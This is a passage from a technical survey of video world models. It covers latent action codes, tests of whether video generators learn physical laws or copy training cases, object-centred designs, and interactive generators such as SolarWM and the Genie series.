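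Dreamer 4's design includes two precautions. The network uses the agent's current task, such as mining iron, to choose actions, but Hafner and colleagues prevent the part that predicts frames from using the task. Otherwise the model could learn that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine iron, whatever the agent does. They also train the frame predictor on an unfiltered sample of the recordings, without the extra clips of successful play they use to train the policy, because too many successes would make its predictions overly optimistic. Confounding may also explain Oasis's unwanted buildings, since players who place a few blocks usually go on to place more.

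### Carrying actions into new scenes

If codes kept their meaning between environments, a model could learn an action in one place and apply it in another. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWorld*, pursued this with continuous codes, which are lists of numbers instead of entries in a vocabulary. A penalty limits the information in each code:

L = −ln p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, z) + β · KL[ q(z | oₜ, oₜ₊₁) ‖ N(0, 1) ]

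The first term is the prediction loss, and the second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. A small β lets the codes distinguish more actions, but the codes for the same action in different environments then overlap less. The inverse model trained on about 2 billion frames from robots, everyday activities and more than 1,000 games. A separate diffusion model then learned to generate frames from the codes.

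To test transfer, Gao and colleagues inferred the codes from one clip and applied them to the first frame of another. Four volunteers judged whether the action carried over in 50 pairs of clips from each of two datasets that were new to the inverse model or differed greatly in context. They accepted 70.5% of the transfers in simulated robot scenes and 61.5% in clips of people handling objects. For a version with eight discrete codes, they accepted 3.5% and 21.5%.

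They also tested planning in four Procgen games, where the agent had to reach the scene in a goal picture within 20 steps. For each scene, they collected 100 examples of each button press and used the average of the inferred codes to represent that button.

| Source of predictions or actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 26.2% |
| World model pretrained without action codes, then trained further | 26.0% |
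| AdaWorld, averaged codes only | 44.8% |
| AdaWorld, trained further on the examples | 56.7% |
| True simulator, same planning method | 80.7% |

The second row shows that ordinary video pretraining was useless for planning with so little labelled data, while the codes helped even before further training. The gap between the last two rows is the performance lost by replacing the true dynamics with learned ones. The training video included Procgen, though, so the games were not new to the model. On a set of simulated robot tasks, a smaller AdaWorld reached only about a fifth of the success rate achieved with the true simulator.

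Games and robot recordings usually have one obvious agent, but ordinary video may show several people, a moving camera and trees in the wind. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on a large collection of YouTube videos to predict V-JEPA 2 features instead of pixels. Continuous action codes could represent a man walking into a room, while discrete codes rendered him as a blob.

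The codes in this model described movement at a place in the image, not the action of a particular kind of body. When Garrido and colleagues transferred the code for a man walking left to a scene with a flying ball, the ball stopped and went left. In a scene with two people, only the person nearest the man's original position moved. Such codes transfer easily between bodies, but their meaning depends on the camera's view.

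A robot command therefore needs a different code for each camera position. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller to turn commands into codes, using labelled robot-arm recordings from Droid. When the controller received only the command, it learned to output a code for no movement, so they also gave it the features of the previous frame.

They then planned three-step arm movements towards a goal picture and compared the total movement with the recorded one. The best version was off by 0.10 metres on average. V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained with true actions throughout, was off by 0.15, and the best action-trained model by 0.05. Codes with too little information gave much larger errors, up to 0.49. These are good results for a forward model trained only on ordinary video, but the movements were short and no robot carried them out. The controller also needed many labels, as its training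 used 3,000 batches of 256 clips.

The training video still limits what a code can produce. Garrido and colleagues trained another version only on Droid and gave it a clip of a person entering a room. It generated a robot arm entering the room, since an arm was the only moving thing it had trained on.

### A shared reference for the codes

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, address the problem of codes that change meaning between scenes. Standard training never compares one clip with another, so it can't make "forward" in a forest match "forward" in a city. But walking forward has similar visible effects in both. Their method measures these effects with a frozen video encoder such as V-JEPA 2. If sᵢ is the encoder's description of frame i, the average change over a clip of K steps is:

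τ = (1/K) Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) = (s_K − s₀)/K

The method averages the clip's codes to get z̄, converts the result into the encoder's feature space with a small network h, and adds a loss:

L = 1 − cos(h(z̄), τ)

When the two directions match, their cosine is 1 and the loss is 0. The loss rises to 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 for opposite ones. Since every clip uses the same encoder, similar effects should receive similar codes. But a passing car also changes the encoder's features, so the method addresses inconsistent codes more directly than it addresses background motion.

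To check the codes, Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise eight movement and camera commands from codes inferred in first-person video, then tested it on third-person video of different scenes. It scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for AdaWorld's codes. On new first-person video, the scores were 0.81 and 0.60, so both methods scored much lower when the viewpoint changed.

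They next adapted video models to these commands with different amounts of labelled video. The table gives the error in the camera's rotation for first-person scenes (lower is better).

| Labelled video | Trained directly on commands | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 1 video (about a minute) | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 50 videos (about two hours) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
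| 50 videos, tested on unseen scenes and styles | 1.23 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

Latent actions were most useful when labels were scarce. With a minute of labelled video, Olaf-World came close to what direct training achieved with two hours. When every method had two hours of labelled video, Olaf-World's advantage was small, and Jiang and colleagues expect it to shrink further if adaptation can change more of the model's weights.

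The results for unseen scenes and styles, in the last row, are the least encouraging. Olaf-World had the lowest error, but it was barely ahead of direct training, and its error was more than three times as high as in familiar scenes and styles. On movement, as opposed to rotation, its error was 13% lower than that of direct training. Aligned codes make new controls easier to learn, but on this evidence they do little to keep them accurate when the surroundings look very different.

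### Folding paper on another desk

Codes can also represent longer behaviour. In *VideoWorld 2*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026) compress about five seconds of video at a time. They found that the codes in an earlier version recorded lighting, textures and camera movement along with the task. In the new system, a pretrained video generator supplies the appearance, so there is less need for the codes to record it. A transformer learns to predict the sequence of codes for a whole task, and the generator turns them into video.

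VideoWorld 2 learned from about seven hours of craft tutorials and was tested on desks, paper and arrangements of blocks that were not in the training set. Given the first frame, it had to generate a video of all seven steps of folding a paper aeroplane or boat. It succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, or 72.3% when the codes were also learned from OpenX, a large collection of robot recordings. Four leading video generators, trained further on the same tutorials with written instructions, never got past the fourth step. VideoWorld 2 also failed every time without its pretrained generator.

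The training data included these tasks, so this is transfer to new surroundings and materials, not to new crafts. An automatic classifier evaluated the steps but did not account for changes in the appearance of the desk or paper. A video of correct folding also doesn't show that the system could control hands.

Ren and colleagues tested control in CALVIN, a simulated robot benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. They pretrained on codes from OpenX, then trained further on 22,000 labelled CALVIN recordings. The robot completed 2.88 tasks on average, compared with 2.36 without pretraining and 2.46 with pretraining on the OpenX videos directly. The codes therefore carried some useful information from real robots to a simulated one, though most of the performance came from training on CALVIN's own labels.

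### How many labels Dreamer 4 needed

Dreamer 4 learns from unlabelled video without inferring codes for the missing actions. When a clip has no actions, the model receives a learned placeholder and predicts the range of possible outcomes. When actions are available, it learns how they narrow that range. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it.

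They then had each model generate 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, from real footage and the player's actions. They compared the frames with the real ones using PSNR and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The results are shares of the improvement that full labelling brings:

share = (score − score with no labels) / (score with all labels − score with no labels)

| Actions supplied in training | Tested on | PSNR | SSIM |
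|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | All Minecraft | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | All Minecraft | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only | Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

Labelling 4% of the video gave the model most or all of the measured benefit, even though the labelled hours were the first in the dataset and came from fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have. But Minecraft has a single set of controls, and the test was short. The scores are also weaker evidence that the model learned rare actions, because a rare action may change only a few pixels, while turning the camera changes nearly all of them.

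The last row of the table is the most relevant to new environments. Actions learned only in the Overworld worked fairly well in both the Nether and the End, even though the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers, looks as different from the Overworld as the Nether does.

But the unlabelled video included both the Nether and the End, and the version of Dreamer 4 trained without Nether footage made poor predictions in the Nether. The model transferred what it had learned about the controls to places it had already seen. The controls also do the same things in all three places, so the experiment did not test whether the model could handle a button whose effect had changed.

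## Whether video models learn laws of motion or copy training cases

Knowing what a button does is only part of prediction. A model also needs to predict how things move when nobody is pressing anything, and two models can do this equally well on familiar video for different reasons. Suppose every ball in the training clips rolls at a constant speed between 1 and 4 metres per second. One model has learned that a ball keeps its speed:

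xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

One model moves each ball at a constant speed, and another moves it as the most similar ball in the training clips moved. Their predictions match for speeds between 1 and 4 metres per second. For a ball rolling at 6 metres per second, the first model predicts that it will travel 6 metres in the next second, while the other predicts about 4 metres.

### Balls outside the training range

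Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran such tests on diffusion models. They used a two-dimensional physics simulator to make videos of three events: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling under gravity. They trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000 to 3 million clips of each event. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the remaining 29. A program measured the speeds in the generated frames.

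The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units. On new cases inside the training range, larger models and more data helped. The average speed error for the rolling ball fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the program measured on real simulator videos. On balls that were slower, faster, smaller or larger than any in training, the 310-million-parameter model with the most data had an error of 0.427, more than 35 times as high. More data did not steadily reduce the error on these balls, which for a 90-million-parameter model was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

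Gaps inside the training range were easier to fill. When Kang and colleagues removed all speeds between 1.25 and 3.75 from the training data, balls in that range drifted towards the slow or the fast training speeds. With a narrower gap, though, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it handled unseen pairs of speeds if training examples surrounded them, but made large errors beyond the outermost examples.

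Another experiment gives more direct evidence of copying. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls moving right, and when they showed it slow balls, it tended to speed them up. When they added mirror images of the clips to the training data, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction partway through, which no law of motion in that data would produce. They suggest that the mirrored clips had become the closest match to the slow ball.

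### Which training case the model imitates

Kang and colleagues tested which features of an object matter most in determining what counts as a close match. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it red squares and blue balls. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a red square became a red ball. Tests with other pairs of features showed that the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then speed, then shape.

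The number of pixels that have to change probably explains this ranking. A square 20 pixels wide covers 400 pixels, and a disc of the same width covers about 314. A red square therefore differs from a red disc in about 86 pixels, all near the corners, but from a blue square in all 400. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with blue balls and red rings. Turning a ring into a ball means filling the hole, which changes many more pixels, and the ranking no longer held. Some red rings became red balls and others became blue rings. The ranking therefore probably depends on the objects and isn't a fixed property of video models. It would still cause errors in a game where a key's shape, not its colour, determines which door it opens.

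The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues tested this with scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. Choosing four objects from eight types gives 70 combinations, and they kept ten for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training clips | Model parameters | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
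|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should make training data more varied, not just larger. The number of clips grew along with the number of combinations, so we can't fully separate their effects using the table. But a hundredfold increase in clips had done little to improve results at speeds outside the training range, which supports their conclusion.

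### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got much more encouraging results from generators that had already trained on large video collections. Their test system was a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamp's angle θ follows:

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ, where ω² = g/L

Here u is the ceiling's horizontal position, L is the lamp's effective length, g is gravity and ζ is a small amount of damping. Each prime mark means a rate of change, so u″ is the ceiling's acceleration.

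Li and colleagues rendered 5,206 training clips from 91 earthquake records, using eight lamp shapes and five lengths. They adapted six generators: Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA. They kept each generator's original weights fixed and trained small added layers. The training loss measured only how well the model removed noise from video and contained no equation of motion.

Each model received a picture of the lamp, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and the ceiling's position 120 times per second. It generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, each after the first based on the last two seconds of its own output. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, the lamp in Wan's videos was off by an average of 18.7 mm, less than the width of one pixel, in 400 unseen cases. Four other models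 were off by 22 to 26 mm, and SANA by 62 mm.

A model could get such scores by reproducing typical swings, so Li and colleagues edited the shaking. In 24 unseen cases, they halved it, replaced it or stopped it after six seconds, making 63 edited versions. A prediction succeeded if its error in the change was less than half the size of the true change, and the predicted and true changes moved together. Wan succeeded on 60 of the 63, SANA on 27, and the others on 53 to 63. The abrupt edits resembled nothing in the training records, so simple replay of training clips can't explain these results.

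### Three levels of a pendulum's law

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the finer details of the law, which barely affect an average error.

For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the lamp responds most strongly to shaking near its natural frequency. This is resonance. The next detail is that the rod has a fixed length, so the lamp must rise as it swings sideways. If D is the distance from the pivot to a point on the lamp and x is its sideways displacement, the rise is:

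z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D

The third effect is softening. In a large swing, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the force pulling the lamp back is weaker than a simple linear law predicts. The time for one full swing therefore grows with the starting angle θ₀ (in radians):

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

A pendulum swing from 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one from 10 degrees. Most training swings were small, so this effect was almost invisible in the data. Li and colleagues measured the squared displacement that each correction contributed, as a share of the swing's own squared displacement.

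| Effect | Share of squared displacement in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 100% (the swing itself) | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along an arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Softening, after two seconds of earlier video | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |
| Softening, from a single frame | 0.74% | 1 of 6 |

For the softening test, Li and colleagues released the lamp with the ceiling still and measured its period. The five successful models all reproduced the lengthening of the period, but not always by the right amount, with medians from 60% to 132% of the true value. To check whether the models were copying the period from the two seconds of earlier video, they replaced that video with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but whose period didn't depend on the swing's size. Most of the softening remained, so the models were not simply copying.

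Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever the network computes internally. By that standard, the models learned a nonlinear effect from a very weak signal. Gravity and damping were the same in every clip, so the result does not show that the models could handle a different law.

### Starting from the wrong state

The last row of the table on softening shows a separate problem. When Li and colleagues gave Hunyuan one picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed motionless in mid-air throughout the video. Given two seconds of earlier motion, the same model made the lamp swing correctly. It had learned how a lamp swings, but it couldn't set up the right starting conditions from a single unfamiliar pose.

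A pendulum's future depends on its angle and its velocity, but one frame shows only the angle, so the model has to infer that the lamp is at rest and about to fall. At 10 or 20 degrees, close to the resting lamps in the training clips, all six models did this in at least 78 of 80 releases. At 45 and 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the softening, and only with three of four random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise). Some of the other models produced swings that grew over time, which is impossible for an unpowered lamp.

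The models also had to work out each lamp's natural period. Li and colleagues supplied two lengths as numbers, from which a model could have calculated it. In one test with Wan, the researchers replaced these numbers with those of a longer lamp, which should have changed the period by 17%. The natural period of the generated swing changed by a median of only 0.31%, so Wan was using the picture rather than the numbers. When two or three lamps hung in the same scene, each swung at its own period, even though the numbers described only one lamp and every training clip had shown a single lamp in the centre.

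The models were robust to wrong numbers because they used the picture. With the true length, a program that solved the equation of motion had an error of 11.5 mm, lower than Wan's. With a wrong length, Wan's error was about 38 mm, while the program's rose to at least 175 mm. A planner with an out-of-date transition table has the same problem as the program.

### Losing the state along the way

Even with the right law and starting point, a model can lose track of the motion later. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that update an explicit state from video models that don't have one. Dreamer, for example, passes a recurrent state directly from each step to the next. Li and colleagues' generators pass only two seconds of generated frames from one window to the next, so any information carried over has to be visible in those frames.

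To measure how much those generated frames added to the error, they replaced them with true ones. This removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error that had built up after the first two seconds. With the model's own frames, the error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, as it would if the errors from each window pointed the same way. Six equal errors that point the same way add up to six times one error, while six unrelated ones partly cancel and typically add up to about √6, or 2.4, times one error. One cause of the growth was a small time lag in each window, which carried over almost in full to the next.

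The motion in the earlier frames mattered much more than their sharpness. Freezing the true video at its last frame kept the images sharp but raised the errors about tenfold. Redrawing the lamp's swing, as generated by a model, in clean images made almost no difference, because they still showed the lamp in slightly wrong places.

These experiments separate three failures that look the same in a single bad video:

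| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the law | A block loses too little speed when it hits the floor | The error remains when the model receives true earlier video |
| The model misreads the starting state | A lamp at 60 degrees hangs motionless | The motion becomes correct after a longer piece of earlier video |
| The model loses the state during a rollout | A lamp swings correctly but gradually falls out of time | True frames at each window remove most of the error |

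The first row comes from an extension in which Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on lamps, double pendulums and rocking blocks. A block that tips back onto the floor should lose some of its rotation at each impact. Wan reproduced at most 31% of this loss over a whole rollout, and still less than half when given true frames at each window. The video compressor preserved the impact when it encoded and decoded real clips, so the error came from the generator. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because softening acts throughout every large swing, while an impact lasts only an instant.

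Kang and colleagues' experiments can't always show which of these failures occurred. Suppose a model trained on speeds up to 4 is given a ball moving at 5 and generates one moving at 4. It may have estimated the speed as 4 and correctly kept it constant, or estimated it as 5 and then slowed the ball down. Both errors would produce the same video.

### Physical information inside the network

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of small versions of three video generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They ran the denoising process backwards from existing videos to approximate the states the network would pass through when generating each one. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from those states whether a video showed a possible event or an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

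The probes for Wan were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 71% for probes on V-JEPA 2's features. Probes on the generator's compressed video input did no better than chance. The generators must therefore compute the relevant information themselves, even though other tests have found that models of this kind often produce impossible events. Esmati and colleagues also recovered the starting position and speed of each ball in Kang and colleagues' clips of thrown balls from the internal states with high accuracy.

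This suggests that the networks often contain the information needed to read the state. It is weaker evidence that they have learned a law, because a ball's speed can be worked out from two frames, and a network may contain that number without using it correctly to generate the next frame. Probes worked best on the middle layers, but corrupting early layers made new videos less plausible than corrupting middle layers did. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show that the models represent physical laws. The result also depended on the number of backward steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, Wan's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise could still regenerate the original video fairly well.

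*LikePhys* (2025) tests video generators without training a probe. It adds noise to simulated clips of physically possible and impossible events, then checks which kind the generator denoises more accurately.

### Asking for a different gravity

A model that has learned a law should also be able to apply it with different constants. *PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) asked three generators (LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter) for specific physical conditions, without training them further, and measured what they produced. The requests covered gravity, bounciness, friction, spring stiffness, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum. In most tests, the model received a starting picture and a text prompt, which might place the scene on the Moon or Jupiter.

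A tracking program followed the object and calculated the physical quantity from its path. On real simulator videos, the measured values rose almost exactly one for one with the true ones. On generated videos, the value requested in the prompt had no detectable effect on the measured value. With one random seed, CogVideoX produced a downward acceleration of about 11.4 metres per second squared for every requested value from 5 to 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. Both CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter made balls bounce with almost no loss of energy, regardless of the bounciness requested.

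Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether a model falls back on one default value or uses the nearest value from its training, but neither explanation fitted the results. In five of the eight cases with enough data, the random seed clearly determined the value. A benchmark that averages over many seeds would not show this, because the average may be a value that no individual video has.

Many of the falling balls followed smooth parabolas, so the models had the general form of the law but used the wrong constant. This looks more like misreading the state than lacking the law, except that the prompt contained the information the models missed. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt described it falling.

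These results cover a narrow range of cases. In ten of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity, no video had motion the tracking program could use. In nine of those ten, the clips were too short for the slow oscillations the test required. The scenes were also simple drawings, unlike most training video, and two of the generators already had newer versions. For all but one of the measurable combinations, the data were too sparse to rule out a small response to the request.

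### Why the studies disagree

Kang and colleagues found that models copied training cases, Li and colleagues found that a model learned a law of motion that worked in unseen cases, and Khanbayov and Kurban found constants that did not change with the request. The tests differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Khanbayov and Kurban |
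|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on general video | None in the main tests | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the test system | Up to 3 million clips | 5,206 clips | None |
| Information about the motion | One or three frames | One frame or two seconds, plus the shaking | Usually one frame and a prompt |
| Distance from training | Speeds up to 50% above the training range | Lengths 14–17% from the nearest training length | Unknown |

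How far a test lies outside the training range probably matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained on lamps 0.81 to 1.51 metres long and tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Because a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, the test lamps' periods were only about 7% to 8% outside the training range. Kang and colleagues' fastest balls were much further outside theirs. Still, the motion of the lamps in Wan's videos implied lengths beyond the training range in every test, with a median error of at most 6.3%. If Wan had copied the nearest training lamp, the implied lengths would have stayed within that range.

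Earlier training on general video also helped models transfer to new cases, and Li and colleagues have the best evidence for this. They trained two models on the same lamp clips without starting from a pretrained generator. Both had about half Wan's error on ordinary cases, and both reproduced the softening after two seconds of earlier video. But they did worse on unfamiliar cases. Their lamps' implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the scene contained three lamps, both models merged them into one in the centre.

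Pretraining alone is not enough. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned an older generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on their videos of rolling balls. Its error outside the training range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. They attribute the higher error to the difference between internet video and their plain coloured shapes. Li and colleagues' clips were also plain, with a black background, so the choice of generator or the method of fine-tuning may also have mattered. Li and colleagues kept the original weights unchanged, which would have preserved what the generators had already learned.

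Extra numerical inputs did not solve the problem in either study. When Kang and colleagues gave the model the balls' initial states as numbers, errors outside the training range rose slightly, and adding descriptions in words raised them much more. The frames already contained that information, and they suspect the additions gave the model more training patterns to memorise. Numbers are more likely to help when they supply information the frames can't show, such as the ceiling's movement between frames.

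Transfer also depends on the type of motion. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) found that video models that take actions as input transferred fairly well with rigid objects, but much less well with soft materials and particles. Larger models and more detailed action inputs helped. Benchmarks on everyday scenes cover many more kinds of motion, but with less control over what the training data contained.

These experiments suggest that a pretrained video model can learn a law of motion well enough to apply it somewhat beyond its training examples, if it can determine the state from the frames. None of them showed a model adapting to a new law or a changed constant. A video model would have to infer a change in gravity from examples, whereas someone using a simulator can make the change by editing one number.

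### One rule for every ball

Another approach is to design the network so that it can't learn a different rule for every place on the screen. Fragkiadaki, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Visual Predictive Models of Physics for Playing Billiards*, did this for simulated billiard tables. Their network sees a square patch of the table centred on one ball:

next 20 velocities = f(last four patches, applied force, memory)

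The program applies the same function f to every ball and moves each one by its predicted velocity. It then draws the new table and repeats. Since the ball is always in the centre of its patch, shifting the whole scene 300 pixels to the right doesn't change the predictions. The design also works with any number of balls.

Fragkiadaki and colleagues trained the network on tables with walls 300 to 550 pixels long and tested it on tables with walls of 800 to 1,200 pixels. It predicted plausible paths on the larger tables, although they show this only through examples. The patches were 600 pixels wide, so on the larger tables a patch could show no wall, and the network had to rely on its memory of the ball's motion. Without that memory, the predicted paths sometimes reversed direction in the middle of the table. Networks trained with two or three balls also worked with up to six, and they handled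 the extra balls much better than a network that received the whole table as one picture.

Planners then used the predictions to choose how hard and in which direction to push a ball towards a target. One planner used the true simulator instead, so its results show how well planning works when the rules of motion are exactly right.

| Source of predictions | Within 10 pixels of target | Within 25 pixels | Within 50 pixels |
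|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| One network for each ball's surroundings | 30% | 56% | 85% |
| One network for the whole table | 15% | 39% | 60% |
| Random push | 3% | 14% | 23% |

The object-centred design doubled the share of most accurate shots but still did far worse than planning with the true rules. The test tables were the same sizes as those in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well planning works on larger ones. Training also required perfect tracking of every ball, which ordinary video doesn't provide.

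### One rule for every tile

Bamford and Lucas (2020), in *Neural Game Engine*, applied a similar idea to games on a grid. Their network converts each tile into a list of numbers, then updates those numbers with the same small rule everywhere, based on the tile and its four neighbours. It applies the rule more than once per frame so that information can travel further. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, whether the player can push a box depends on what is behind it, two tiles from the player. With only one update per frame, the network never learned the game accurately.

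The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so a trained network can run on a level of any size. Bamford and Lucas tested their Sokoban model on grids from 30 by 30 to 100 by 100 tiles, much larger than those in training. It predicted every tile correctly over 500 steps. The model transfers unusually well for one that learned from pixels because Sokoban's rules are local and the same everywhere on the grid.

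Results on nine other games were more mixed. The network predicted tiles perfectly over 100 steps in four of the ten games, including Sokoban, and came close in most of the rest. Its lowest score was 0.73 out of 1 on Aliens, where enemies shoot at random and appear from unmarked places. The network also can't represent changes that affect the whole screen at once.

The network also fails when the image doesn't show part of the game's state. If the player's tile changes when it picks up a key, the network learns that the new tile can open a door, but if the picture stays the same, the network has no record of the key by the next frame. Even KeyDoor's badge in the corner of the image might not help, because the badge can be many tiles from the door and the rule only combines nearby tiles. The network doesn't need to relearn the rules for each layout, but every relevant fact must be visible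 close to where it matters.

### Finding the objects automatically

Recent models are designed to work without objects that have already been tracked or a screen already divided into tiles. Many use slots, a small set of latent vectors that compete to represent parts of a scene. Ideally, each slot follows one object, and a shared predictor estimates how all the slots will change.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) describes several ways to use slots. SlotFormer predicts them with a transformer, SOLD combines them with Dreamer-style reinforcement learning, and Slot-MPC searches for actions by predicting future slots. According to *GOLeWM* (2026), Causal-JEPA instead hides some objects' features and learns to predict them from the others, using a separately trained object encoder whose weights stay fixed.

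Reading the state is again a problem with slots. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that a learned slot will match one physical object. In the key-and-door game, a single slot might cover both the agent and the key beside it. A predictor would then have no separate slot for tracking the key when the agent walks away.

Other designs build in part of the physics. *MOSH-WM* (2026) gives its predictor a state that loosely follows Hamiltonian mechanics, in which a function for the system's energy determines how it moves. Zidan and colleagues suggest adding explicit physical knowledge or simulators to video generators, because current generators capture common patterns, such as objects falling, without enforcing the laws behind them. Building in a law makes a model less flexible. The law helps in every environment that obeys it, but a video game in which boxes float or balls speed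 up after a collision may not obey it.

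## Interactive video generators in scenes they were not trained on

Large video generators are far less restricted than models with built-in rules. They can start from almost any picture, such as a photograph of a river or a drawing of a stained-glass landscape, even if it looks nothing like the training video. An interactive version lets a person move around inside the resulting scene. In such unfamiliar scenes, it is hard to check whether the generator correctly predicts what happens next, because nobody knows, for example, how a stained-glass river should flow.

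### How a generator becomes interactive

An ordinary video generator produces all the frames of a clip together, and each frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones. A game can't work this way, because the player hasn't chosen the later actions yet. An interactive generator instead produces frames in order, takes a control input at each step, and uses the frames it has already generated as its memory. In Zhu's notation, it samples each new frame from p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

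Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SolarWM*, converted existing generators into interactive ones that follow a camera path. They built four models, with 5 billion to 33 billion parameters, in three stages:

1. Add the control. The generator still sees the whole clip at once, but it now also receives the camera's position in every frame.
2. Hide the future. The model learns to predict each block of frames from the true earlier frames only. This stage is short, because the model has already learned how things look and move.
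3. Train on the model's own output. The model continues from frames that it generated itself, as it will in use.

The third stage has no recording to compare with, since the model's own frames soon differ from any real video. Instead, it uses distribution matching, which makes the interactive model's videos statistically similar to those of the original two-way model. Each update moves a generated video x in the direction

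s_real(x) − s_fake(x)

Each s is a score, the direction in which x would become more probable. s_real comes from the two-way model, and s_fake comes from a second network that keeps training on the interactive model's output. Suppose a video is a single number, and the outputs form a bell curve around 0 for the two-way model and around 2 for the interactive model, both with a variance of 1. Then s_real is 0 − x and s_fake is 2 − x. The difference, s_real − s_fake, is −2 for every x, so training pushes the interactive model's outputs down towards 0. Once the two curves match, the difference is zero.

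Huang and colleagues trained their 5-billion-parameter model on clips of only five seconds, but it could generate an hour of recognisable video without a restart. Distribution matching discourages the picture from decaying, but it adds no information about what an action does. If the two-way model makes dropped glasses bounce, the interactive model trained to match it will learn to do the same.

### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

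Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known attempt to make an interactive video generator work in any scene. The first Genie represented actions in two-dimensional games with eight learned codes. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional scenes and keyboard and mouse controls. It compresses each frame into a latent state, and a transformer uses diffusion to generate the next latent state from the past ones and the player's action. To strengthen the player's control, it uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the action.

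Genie 2 generated each world from one picture, usually made by an image generator. For a picture of a robot in a forest, the model had to infer that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees. It could also animate an artist's concept drawings. In its failures, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing, and a snowboarder did parkour instead of snowboarding. Simulations were limited to about a minute, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that they often went wrong much earlier.

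*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a model that starts from a text description and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Players can also type events, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Google opened the model to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Access expanded to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

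| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Starts from | An image | Text | Text or an image |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation, typed events | Keyboard and mouse, typed events and camera changes |
| Stated duration | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | Around a minute |

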